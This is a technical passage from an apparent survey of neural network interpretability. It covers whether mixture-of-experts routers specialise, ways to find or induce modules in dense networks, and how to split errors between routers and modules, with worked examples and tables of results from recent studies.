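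Lasy and colleagues then used features to write better descriptions of experts. Their method, also called RouterInterp, takes the 45 most predictive features for each expert. For each feature, a language model reads passages in which the feature was active, including some where the router selected the expert and some where it did not. The model then combines its findings for all the features into one description of the expert. A second model reads this description and 100 new passages, 15 of which contain tokens that the expert received, and picks out the passages that fit it.

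| Method | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Answering yes to every passage would give an F1 score of 0.26 here, because 15 per cent of the passages are correct. In the test by Herbst and colleagues, half the snippets were correct, so the same strategy would have scored 0.67. They also took their snippets from each expert's strongest responses, which helps explain how labels that scored above 0.8 in their test can score much lower on ordinary text.

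Even RouterInterp's descriptions are only moderately accurate. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47, so more than half of the passages picked out using an expert's description did not use that expert. Many descriptions list unrelated things. One expert responds to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs, and another to medical conditions and electronic components. Someone predicting what the router will send to an expert may therefore need a list of topics instead of a single name.

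### What each expert adds to a feature

The eight experts that process a token in Qwen3-30B-A3B do not contribute equally to the result. In November 2026, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), introduced a way to measure each expert's share. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of a whole mixture layer, which is a weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs:

y = Σ gⱼuⱼ

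Here uⱼ is the output of expert j and gⱼ is its router weight. The autoencoder calculates the strength of feature i by comparing y with a fixed list of numbers wᵢ and adding a constant bᵢ. This value is called the pre-activation:

fᵢ = wᵢ·y + bᵢ

Substituting the sum for y splits the pre-activation into one term per expert, plus the constant:

fᵢ = Σ gⱼ(wᵢ·uⱼ) + bᵢ

The split is exact because the calculation up to this point uses only multiplication and addition. The autoencoder then keeps the values of the 100 strongest features unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

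Suppose the router selects two experts, and the constant is −0.4.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Router weight, gⱼ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Match with the feature, wᵢ·uⱼ | 5 | 1 |
| Contribution, gⱼ(wᵢ·uⱼ) | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Share of the contributions | 88% | 12% |

The feature's strength is 3.0 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 3.0. Expert 1 has 60 per cent of the router's weight but supplies 88 per cent of the positive contributions to the feature. If expert 2's match were −2, its contribution would be −0.8 and the feature's strength would fall to 1.8. Zhuo and colleagues count negative contributions as zero, so expert 1's share would then be 100 per cent. Their shares therefore show which experts activate a feature, but not which ones weaken it.

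They applied the method to three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features in each. They averaged each expert's share of a feature over 1.5 billion tokens and called the expert dominant for that feature if its average share was at least 20 per cent. With 128 experts, an equal share would be 0.8 per cent.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with one dominant expert | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
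| Features with no dominant expert | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Pairs of experts that share no dominated feature | 37.8% | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Average overlap between two experts' sets | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Experts' contributions to a feature were far more concentrated than their router weights. In layer 30, the largest of the eight weights averaged 0.23, while the largest contribution averaged 0.51. The smallest weight averaged 0.07, and the smallest contribution 0.005. Many experts therefore add very little of any given feature to the tokens they process.

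The tiny overlap between experts' sets of features is weak evidence that the experts specialise. In layer 30, only about 24 per cent of the features have two or more dominant experts, and there are 8,128 possible pairs of experts. Assigning the same numbers of dominant experts at random would give an average overlap of about 0.2 per cent, slightly more than the measured one. Having one dominant expert per feature doesn't prove that the division is meaningful either. The features are very narrow (one responds to the loop condition of a binary search), so even an arbitrary rule that always sent similar tokens to the same expert would give most features a dominant expert.

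Better evidence comes from what the features in a set have in common. Zhuo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 features for each expert in layer 30. For expert 50, 86.7 per cent of the descriptions concerned Java development, compared with 1.9 per cent of a random sample from the other experts. For expert 1, 78.1 per cent concerned geometry, compared with 2.0 per cent. Pairs of experts from the same broad domain also made up 19 of the 20 pairs with the most overlap, but only 12.8 per cent of all pairs.

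GPT-5.5 also gave each expert a short label and sorted the 128 labels into 11 domains. Computing had 28 experts, text form (such as punctuation and page layout) had 21, and mathematics and reasoning had 20. Experts within a domain mostly had different specialities. For example, computing had separate experts for Java, system administration and web pages.

Several labels still join unrelated subjects, much as Lasy and colleagues would predict. Expert 72 is labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", and expert 111 "Python competitive programming and Star Wars". The labels may hide more such mixtures, because the model writing them was told to use at most nine words and drop lesser themes that did not fit. The instructions also asked for 6 to 13 domains, so the number 11 is not a natural property of the layer. The autoencoder missed a quarter of the variation in layer 30's output,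 and the study covered only one model.

### Similar representations and similar experts

Both feature methods describe experts in human terms. In April 2026, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), argued that there may be no reason to expect such terms to fit. If h is a token's internal representation and P is the router's table of weights, the router's scores are Ph. For two tokens, the difference between their scores is P(h₁ − h₂), and its length obeys

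‖P(h₁ − h₂)‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that the table can stretch any list of numbers. Two nearly identical representations must therefore get nearly identical scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version that uses only the directions in which real tokens vary most, and they confirmed the pattern in five models.

Tokens with the same scores can still be very different, because P may ignore the direction in which they differ. The paper's abstract calls similarity both necessary and sufficient for using similar experts, but its measurements support only the claim that it is sufficient.

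The load-balancing loss affects which directions the router ignores. Suppose each token's representation is μ + ξ, where μ is the same for all tokens and ξ varies. The router's scores are then Pμ + Pξ. If Pμ favours some experts, it pushes every token towards them. Training can remove this imbalance by making Pμ equal for all experts, since adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax. In a small batch of similar texts, μ may include their subject, and the router then learns to ignore the subject, which its experts would otherwise specialise in. This could explain the results of Qiu and colleagues.

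The mathematics does not rule out subject experts, because texts on the same subject may have similar representations. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick therefore examined which experts three mixture-of-experts models used to process solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions. Solutions to the same question by different writers shared about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, and so did solutions to different questions by the same writer. A writer's style therefore affected routing about as much as the question did. Because every text was about competition mathematics, the result is evidence against experts for particular problems but does not show whether some experts specialise in mathematics as a whole.

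They also found that the late layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to process the text of a difficult exam question and an article about Wimbledon. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10 per cent, but the error rose much more once the text included the model's answers. A label based only on prompts could therefore miss most of what a late expert does.

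### Paths through several layers

A router ignores some directions in a token's representation, so the representation can be split into a part that can affect the choice of experts and a part that cannot. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 2,048 numbers per token and has 128 experts per layer, so at most 128 directions can affect the choice and at least 1,920 cannot. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) makes this split in six models and calls the two parts router-visible and router-blind.

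In the middle layers, information about a token's language, position and exact word was mostly in the router-blind part. The visible part predicted the top expert in the same layer about 99 per cent of the time, but the top expert in the next layer only about 35 per cent of the time. The blind part predicted the next layer's top expert 65 to 75 per cent of the time. So each router uses different information, most of which was in the blind part one layer earlier.

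Ye and colleagues concluded that a sequence of expert choices can reveal a lot, even though a single choice reveals little. They recorded the top expert in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens in English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens that followed the same path through these experts often had related meanings across languages. One path contained words for "overseas", and another contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald's. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon followed different paths in a Python type annotation, before a list and in a clock time.

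With 32 experts and nine layers there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so tokens that share one are bound to be similar in some respect. Ye and colleagues compared the visible and blind parts by clustering each in the same way. An automated judge rated at least 95 per cent of the clusters from both as coherent. Blind clusters group repetitions of a word, with an average of only 1.1 distinct tokens in a sample of ten, while visible clusters group words with a similar role and average 4.3.

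Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 91 per cent of the tokens in short passages from the expert selections alone, so the middle-layer results do not mean that routing hides which words a text contains.

A path describes a group of tokens well, but it does not identify the function of any single expert. Each expert lies on one in 32 of all possible paths, and each of those paths combines it with a different set of experts in the other layers. Removing the expert would disrupt all of these paths.

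### Forcing tokens onto a path

Ye and colleagues observed the paths that tokens take but did not change them. In *What MoE Routing Controls* (November 2026), Athmaram, Rao and Ma tested whether the paths affect what a model writes. They ran a few example words through Qwen3-30B-A3B and recorded the expert that most often scored highest in each layer. While the model generated text, they added a constant to the router's scores for those experts. For comparison, they did the same with paths of randomly chosen experts.

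Sending the colon in a Python type annotation along the path for clock times made the model write strings of digits instead of types. Digits rose from 9 to 79 per cent of the characters, while on a random path they made up 2 per cent. Part of the effect came from the model reading its own output, since one digit makes another more likely. Steering only the first four tokens still raised the share of digits to 60 per cent.

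Paths for subjects had a weaker effect. A path built from Chinese words about religion raised the probability of English religious words to 7.1 times its level on a random path. The two sets of words share no tokens, so the path must carry something about meaning. But the probability was still only about 0.8 per cent, and the model's text hardly changed. Of the paths for nine subjects, those for religion and money had a strong effect, the one for law had a weak effect, and the other six had no reliable effect. The path for nature raised the probability of religious words and lowered that of words about nature.

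The intervention was also much stronger than normal routing. It gave the chosen experts about 96 per cent of the router's weight, while a top expert normally gets about 42 per cent. When Athmaram and colleagues set the weight to 42 per cent, the religion experts still raised the probability to 3.5 times the normal level, although the effect was not statistically significant on a second list of words. The effect disappeared at 12.5 per cent, which is an equal share for each of eight experts.

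They then removed one expert that the router had chosen without intervention, in one layer. Seven other experts still ran in that layer, and the other 47 layers were unchanged. On prompts about religion, this lowered the probability of religious words by 0.09 percentage points more than removing a comparable expert did, with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.43 to 0.24). The experts on a path can therefore push the model towards a subject even if no single one is necessary.

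### Whether the findings conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Lasy and colleagues described everything the router sends to an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues counted only the features to which the expert contributes a lot. Since the weakest of eight selected experts supplies only about half a per cent of a feature, an expert could receive a wide mixture of tokens but have a large effect on only a few kinds. That expert would appear to handle a mixture in the first study and to specialise in the second.

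The studies also covered different models. Zhuo and colleagues found Java and geometry experts in Qwen3, whose training balanced the load across experts over large and varied batches. Lasy and colleagues studied OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. If the load-balancing argument is right, Qwen3's experts should have more coherent specialisms because of this training alone. Applying both methods to one model would show how much of the difference in findings comes from the method.

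The evidence conflicts on how common single-subject experts are. Lasy and colleagues expect an expert that often handles Spanish to have many other roles, with Spanish only a small part of its work. That is hard to reconcile with an expert for which 87 per cent of the described features concern Java. The mixed labels in the same layer suggest that both kinds of expert exist, but no one has counted them with a method that doesn't limit the number of themes an expert can have.

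Zhou and colleagues offer a way to reconcile subject experts with mixed ones by looking at individual neurons. They measured a neuron's importance from its activation, the router's weight for its expert and the length of the vector the neuron adds to the output. In six models, they compared the most important 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer across samples of text. These sets overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent when two samples came from the same domain and by 15 to 24 per cent when they came from different domains. Chance would give about 6 per cent.

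For each domain, between 13 and 23 per cent of the experts held 66 to 83 per cent of the neurons that were important only for that domain, and the router favoured these experts on text from it. The same experts also held neurons for other domains, so the main expert for mathematics can also serve other subjects. Some of this pattern is built into the measure, which includes the router's weight. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert ran, the link between neurons and routing weakened but remained in every model.

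What an engineer can safely call an expert depends on what the name is for:

| Evidence | What a name based on it can predict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects on which the router selects the expert | Where the expert will be busy | Whether format or style is the real cause |
| Features that predict selection | Which tokens the expert will receive | Whether it does anything important with them |
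| Features to which the expert contributes most | What the expert adds to its layer's output | Whether later layers use it |
| Paths through several layers | Which tokens the model treats alike | What any single expert does |
| Forced routing | What the expert can make the model do | Whether it does so at normal weights |
| Removal | What the model loses without the expert | What the expert does that others can replace |

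"Java expert" is a reasonable name for expert 50 if it means that the expert mostly adds features related to Java. It would be risky to infer from the name what deleting the expert would do, because Zhuo and colleagues did not remove any experts. They hypothesise that removing an expert should mainly affect the features it dominates.

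## Finding or inducing modules in ordinary networks

In a mixture of experts, an engineer fixes the boundaries between modules before training. A dense network has no such boundaries, but its neurons might still form groups that do separate jobs. Researchers have looked for these groups in trained networks and have also changed how networks are trained to make them form.

### Why separate groups are easier to study

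Suppose a researcher wants to know which of 64 neurons a network needs for recognising the digit 7. Any subset could be the answer, so there are 2⁶⁴ possibilities, or about 18 billion billion. Suppose also that the neurons form four groups of 16, and that the effect of removing neurons from one group never depends on the other groups. The researcher can then search each group separately, which leaves 4 × 2¹⁶ possibilities, or 262,144.

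Connections between groups quickly weaken this argument. If each group's behaviour also depends on m neurons outside it, each search has to cover 16 + m neurons. The total becomes 4 × 2^(16+m), which doubles each time m increases by one.

| Outside neurons that affect each group | Possibilities to search |
|---|---|
| 0 | 262,144 |
| 4 | about 4.2 million |
| 16 | about 17 billion |
| 48 | about 74 billion billion |

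In the last row every group depends on the whole network, so four separate searches take four times as long as a single one.

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about ReLU neurons, which are either on or off for a given input. It concludes that dividing the neurons into separate groups gives a network far fewer on/off patterns and therefore a simpler function. But any pattern in one group can occur with any pattern in another, so a network of 64 neurons can still have 2⁶⁴ patterns. The groups make the network easier to analyse because each can be studied separately.

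In practice the saving is also much smaller than this, because nobody tries every subset. Automated methods look for a circuit, the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, by removing connections one at a time and keeping those that matter. Two fully connected layers of 64 neurons have 4,096 connections between them, but only 1,024 if the layers are split into four separate groups of 16 neurons each. A method that tests each connection once would therefore run a quarter as many tests.

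### Masking the weights of a trained network

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules made of individual weights, since two functions can share a neuron while using different weights. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on a whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a sub-task, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply.
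3. Give each weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. Draw a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities and multiply the weights by it.
4. Adjust the probabilities so that the masked network does well on the sub-task, with a penalty for keeping weights.
5. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5.

The mask has to be all or nothing because intermediate values would rescale the weights and could change what the network computes.

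A successful mask does not prove that the original network used those weights for the sub-task. Golechha and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found sub-networks capable of various tasks inside a network with random weights. Csordás and colleagues therefore inverted their masks, removing the weights they had found and keeping the rest. If the sub-task then fails while other tasks still work, the original network depended on those weights for the sub-task.

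They tested for two properties. The first was that different functions use different weights. In networks that added or multiplied two-digit numbers and gave the last two digits of the result, the two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in between. So the networks specialised to some extent.

The second property was whether a network uses the same weights when it needs the same function twice. The network received four numbers and output a + b and c + d, with separate input and output neurons for each sum. The networks learned addition twice, although one set of weights for it would have been enough. Removing the weights for the first sum from a feed-forward network cut its accuracy on that sum from 100 to 20 per cent, while accuracy on the second sum was still 94 per cent. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, accuracy after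 the removal was 2 per cent on the first sum and 100 per cent on the second.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that moving the data is the difficult part. To share one adder, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to the same neurons in the same format, then send each result to the right output. The weights that carry the numbers also transform them, and training rarely finds weights that deliver both pairs in the same format. If they are right, this is a reason to build modules into the network, because a designed routing mechanism can carry data without altering it.

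The lack of reuse also affected how the networks handled new combinations. In one test, a network translated commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". After training it on every kind of command, the researchers trained a mask on examples in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. The masked network did badly on those combinations, and in the recurrent version the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for "jump". The network had evidently learned separate weights for particular combinations, even though one rule covers them all. The networks were small, and the experiments do not show whether large language models duplicate functions in the same way.

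### Penalising connections between groups

Golechha and colleagues measured how well a layer divides into groups by comparing the squared weights inside the groups with all the squared weights:

C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

This clusterability score is 1 if no connections cross between groups, and about 1/k for a random division into k equal groups. When a clustering algorithm divided a trained image classifier into two groups, the score was about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for a random division. With equal groups, that means the weights between groups were typically about 80 per cent as large as those within them. Results were similar for a small language model, Pythia-70m.

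They then trained networks to minimise L − λC, where L is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the reward for separation. The groups were four equal blocks of neurons, chosen before training. A small transformer learned to add numbers perfectly with every component fully divided into separate groups. On CIFAR-10, the circuit for recognising a class was on average 61.25 per cent larger in an ordinary network than in one trained for clusterability. Some of this difference is expected, because a network with few connections between groups has fewer connections that could belong to a circuit.

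Smaller circuits would be more useful if each group also had a recognisable job, but what the paper said about this changed between versions. The first version, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, reported that groups specialised. For example, one group alone could recognise ships, and another could recognise trucks. In the language model GPT-2, most examples needed only one or two groups after the new training, while many needed three or four after ordinary training.

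The third version, which has the current title, concludes that the new training produces no additional specialisation. Groups in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network also specialised in classes. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single group usually could not handle an example alone under either kind of training. Groups in a Gemma model trained on chemistry hardly specialised, and the ordinary version performed better. The finding about smaller circuits remained. Rewarding clusterability therefore makes groups easier to isolate, but there is little evidence that it gives them clearer functions.

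An older method, brain-inspired modular training, lets the groups emerge during training. It gives each neuron a position in space, penalises long connections, and occasionally swaps neurons to shorten the connections that remain (Nainani, 2024). In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani compares it with four other ways of training a digit classifier and reports that it led to smaller circuits that were faster to find.

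In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) applied the idea to agents that learn to move around a small grid. Each agent used a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With a strong enough penalty, the network split into one module for each axis of movement: left–right, up–down and, in a three-dimensional grid, forward–backward. Changing a module's weights confirmed which axis it controlled. The agents' success rate fell moderately as the penalty increased.

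In the two tasks that involved avoiding obstacles, the modules became completely independent. In a third task, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, and both modules kept using the input that identified the key. No penalty could remove that connection without making the task impossible. The tasks were also easy to divide into modules because the network received a separate coordinate for each direction and each action moved the agent in only one direction, whereas photographs and sentences are not already separated in this way.

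### Making groups compete for inputs

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (August 2026), Rossigneux and Haroun argued that training for clusterability reduces accuracy without giving modules meaningful roles. They instead divide a layer into groups without restricting the weights. For each image, the group with the strongest activations passes on its output, and the outputs of the other groups are set to zero.

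Training converts the strengths of the groups' activations into probabilities with a softmax, then adds a multiple of Hₛ − Hᵤ to the ordinary loss. This rewards decisive choices and even use of the groups, which Kirsch and colleagues' two entropies measure. The added term does not use the class labels. The groups can grow or shrink during training, within a fixed total size. The method saves no computation in the divided layer, because every group must run before the strongest can be identified.

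The main comparison used 100 classes of photographs and four groups in one layer. The last column shows the mutual information between the class and the strongest group, converted to bits (maximum 2).

| Training method | Accuracy | Class information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.05 |
| Clusterability | 57.7% | 0.07 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.94 |

These figures give little support to the claim about accuracy, since training for clusterability and training by competition both lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. On CIFAR-100, both methods scored slightly higher than ordinary training, though the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

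The difference in class information is large, but the comparison unfairly favours competition because the other two networks use all four groups together, so the strongest group need not indicate the class. Removing groups is a fairer test. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that was most often strongest for it, then removed one group at a time. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the network lost on the removed group's classes than on other classes.

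| Training method | Second hidden layer | Third hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Clusterability | 21.9 | 13.9 |
| Competition | 11.0 | 18.2 |

In the second layer, the groups trained for clusterability were the most specialised, and competition was hardly better than ordinary training. Competition produced the most specialised groups only in the third layer. It divided the classes almost evenly among the four groups, while training for clusterability assigned most of them to one or two groups in the third layer. Training for clusterability can therefore produce groups with distinct roles, but it divides the classes unevenly among them.

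Competition produced recognisable categories. Classes of the same broad kind, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. With 16 groups, competition reached an accuracy of 56.8 per cent, compared with 51.0 for a router trained jointly with the groups. This fits the earlier evidence that training a router and its modules together is difficult.

Another experiment kept all the groups active during training while still rewarding decisive choices between groups and even use of them. Which group was strongest depended on the input's class, but the network did much worse when only that group ran. A group can therefore respond to a recognisable category and still depend on the others to classify it.

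### Modules that are not sets of neurons

All these methods assume that a module consists of particular neurons or weights. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, October 2026) drops that assumption. Suppose a network represents two unrelated quantities, a and b, with two neurons whose activations are a + b and a − b. Both neurons respond to both quantities, so removing either neuron damages both quantities. But half the sum of the activations is a, and half the difference is b. A researcher can set half the sum to zero and convert back to neuron activations, which removes a and leaves b intact.

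Saha and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a matrix Q that converts a layer's activations h into a new vector z = Qh. One part of z is meant to serve function A, another to serve function B, and a third to hold everything else. They compared three kinds of matrix. The most restricted only reorders the neurons, which tests for modules made of whole neurons. The second can also rotate the activations, and the third can apply any reversible linear change, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches them.

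They tested the result by removing each part in turn. If removing the first part harms only function A and removing the second harms only function B, the functions are separable. They applied this test to recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They tried to separate the task of responding in the opposite direction to a signal from the task of reporting which of two signals was stronger. The scores below reflect both the intended damage and the side effects, and 0 means no separation. Softplus and tanh are functions that turn a neuron's input into its activation.

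| How the activations are divided | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By whole neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After any permitted linear change | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, the two tasks appeared inseparable at the level of whole neurons but became partly separable after a change in the directions used to describe the activations (a change of basis). A network with a low clusterability score may therefore still have separate functions, because the score depends on which neurons the weights connect.

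The evidence from larger models is weaker. In an image model, Saha and colleagues separated a picture's content from its artistic style. Pictures that were close together in the style part were 16 times as likely to share a style as pictures that were close together in the content part. With reordering alone, they were only 1.1 times as likely. Language models gave similar results for grammar and meaning. But these tests did not remove anything from the models, so they show that two kinds of information can be separated, not that the models process them separately.

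Even when the removal test succeeds, the parts do not have their own weights, so an engineer cannot run or replace one by itself. They are also hard to follow from layer to layer, because activation functions act on individual neurons and can mix the parts again. They are mainly useful for making targeted changes to a network's behaviour, such as disabling one task while leaving another intact.

### If individual neurons are already readable

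Other researchers argued in late 2026 that a change of basis is less necessary because most neurons can be understood as they are. Their evidence includes the audits described earlier and Cammarata's re-examination of InceptionV1, an early image model that had helped persuade researchers that networks mix unrelated concepts. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after standard improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in that model.

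*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. According to inneratom-ai, keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts selected by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by just 2.9 per cent. But this model selects 8 of 256 experts, so the router had already excluded about 97 per cent of the experts' neurons. When inneratom-ai allowed dense models the same rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 per cent. Routing may therefore still leave fewer neurons to examine, although the models differ in other ways.

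At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact a model has learned usually requires changing many neurons, but these generally represent related concepts. Shone and Dunlap also tried using neurons for safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the task. Neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

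testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work of Tigges and colleagues but points out that interpretability research also aims to anticipate how models behave in unfamiliar situations. A description based on how a neuron responds to ordinary text may not hold there.

If most neurons in dense networks are readable, modular designs lose much of their advantage in making individual parts understandable. The hopes of running inference with less compute and of replacing or adding parts are unaffected, because they depend on whether parts can be separated, which readable neurons do not guarantee. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both when the answer is the Gospel writer and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its function is easy to describe, but removing it could affect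 two unrelated facts. Arora and colleagues have developed a way to trace circuits directly through neurons, which could show what neurons work together on a given input. There is less to trace when groups of neurons have fewer connections between them.

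## Telling a router's errors from a module's errors

When a modular network gives a wrong answer, an engineer can ask whether another of its modules would have done better. Suppose the router picks one module per input, and let Lᵢ be the loss when module i handles the input. The loss under the chosen module splits into two parts:

L(chosen) = min Lᵢ + [L(chosen) − min Lᵢ]

The lowest loss any module reaches, min Lᵢ, is the module error, and the difference in brackets is the routing error. For example, the chosen module might give the correct digit a probability of 0.2, while the best module gives it 0.6. With −ln p as the loss, the total is 1.61, of which 0.51 is module error and 1.10 is routing error. If the engineer only counts answers as right or wrong, each wrong answer is entirely a routing error if another module is right, and entirely a module error if none is.

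Each diagnosis suggests a different repair. For a routing error, the engineer can freeze the modules and retrain the router, which is usually small. No change to the router will fix a module error, so the engineer has to train the modules further on such inputs, enlarge them or add a new one. Module errors also include some that no repair can remove, such as those caused by mislabeled images.

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) derives a similar split of the error for networks that use one expert per input. If simple boundaries separate the regions of the input space and each region has a strong expert, one part of the error is the distance between the best expert in each region and the true function. The rest comes from learning the routing rule while the experts are still changing.

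### Correcting for lucky guesses

Suppose a digit classifier with five modules misreads 100 test images. An engineer runs each image through the four modules the router didn't choose, and for 60 of the images at least one module gives the right digit. That suggests 60 routing errors and 40 module errors.

Some of those right answers may be luck. A module that guesses at random among ten digits is right one time in ten. Four such modules all miss with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so at least one is right 34 per cent of the time. If R is the number of genuine routing errors, the 60 cases consist of R plus 34 per cent of the remaining images:

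R + 0.344 × (100 − R) = 60

This gives R ≈ 39, which leaves 61 module errors. Most of the errors are now module errors, so the correction shifts the priority from improving the router to improving the modules.

The estimate assumes that in a genuine routing error a suited module always gives the right answer. It also assumes that in a module error the other four modules guess independently, with all ten digits equally likely. Changing only the assumption about guessing changes the result a great deal:

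| How unsuited modules guess | Chance that at least one of four is right | Routing errors | Module errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are never right by luck | 0% | 60 | 40 |
| All four make the same random guess | 10% | 56 | 44 |
| Each guesses independently among ten digits | 34% | 39 | 61 |
| Each guesses independently among five plausible digits | 59% | 2 | 98 |

An engineer should therefore measure how often modules give the right answer on inputs they are unsuited to, for instance by testing each module on separate images of digits it generally reads badly.

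When there are only two classes, chance alone can make at least one of several classifiers right on nearly every case. *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) describes five simple classifiers for a two-class problem. The best was right on 53.5 per cent of cases and the others on about 50 per cent, yet at least one was right on 99.5 per cent. Five independent random guesses would include a right answer 97 per cent of the time. The classifiers may still have been reliable in different regions of the input space, which a good selector could exploit, but we cannot tell this from the 99.5 per cent figure.

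Errors are easier to attribute when the modules' tasks don't overlap. Krishnamurthy and Watkins, for example, trained experts on separate pairs of digits, such as 3 and 4 or 6 and 9. An expert trained only on 6s and 9s has no reason to give any other answer. If the network reads a 4 as a 9, the router must have picked the wrong expert, and if it reads a 4 as a 3, the router picked the right expert but the expert failed. But Krishnamurthy and Watkins deliberately avoided pairing digits that networks often confuse, such as 4 and 9. This leaves the hardest distinctions to the router, so many errors would count as routing errors simply because of how the digits were divided.

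### Trying other routes in a language model

No single expert in a language model gives an answer. An engineer has to compare routes, meaning sets of experts for one token, by the prediction that the whole model makes with each. One layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B allows about 1.4 trillion sets of eight experts, so testing them all is impossible. In May 2026 Yoon and colleagues tested a sample:

1. Let the model solve a problem, and keep a solution whose final answer is correct.
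2. For one token and one layer, take the 32 experts with the highest router scores.
3. Add random noise to those scores and select the top eight. Repeat this to get 32 alternative routes, each with the same computing cost as the standard one.
4. For each route, recompute the experts' weights, run the rest of the model and record the probability of the token that actually came next.

They sorted tokens into three groups by the average probability under the 32 alternatives. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, on solutions to 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition math problems.

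| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability under the alternatives | above 90% | 50–90% | 50% or less |
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Standard route is the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability under the standard route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability under the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |

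The choice of route hardly matters for confident tokens, but the standard route was the best for only 0.8 per cent of fragile tokens. For fragile tokens, the best route gave the next token a probability 20.4 percentage points higher than the standard route did.

If the standard route were another random draw, it would be the best of the 33 routes about 3 per cent of the time. It was the best only 0.8 per cent of the time, but it came sixth to tenth on 26 per cent of fragile tokens, compared with 15 per cent expected by chance. The standard route has no added noise, so it probably lies near the middle of the sampled routes and seldom at either extreme. These results suggest that on fragile tokens the router's choice is roughly average among plausible routes.

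An average route can do much worse than the best one even when nothing is wrong with the router. The highest of 33 draws from a bell curve lies about two standard deviations above the mean, so if the probabilities under different routes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected gap is about 20 points. The measured gap therefore shows that routes differ considerably, but not that a router could have identified the best one in advance.

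The pattern recurred in other layers and models, though the standard route was sometimes the best more often than chance:

| Fragile tokens on MATH | Standard route is best | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, first layer | 4.1% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, middle layer | 2.9% | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, last layer | 0.8% | 20.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, last layer | 1.8% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, last layer | 0.6% | 24.9 |
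| OLMoE-1B-7B, last layer | 6.4% | 20.8 |

Yoon and colleagues suggest that the gap grows with depth because no later layer can correct a choice made in the last layer. The gap in Qwen3's last layer was also 19 to 21 points on two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Why training can miss better routes

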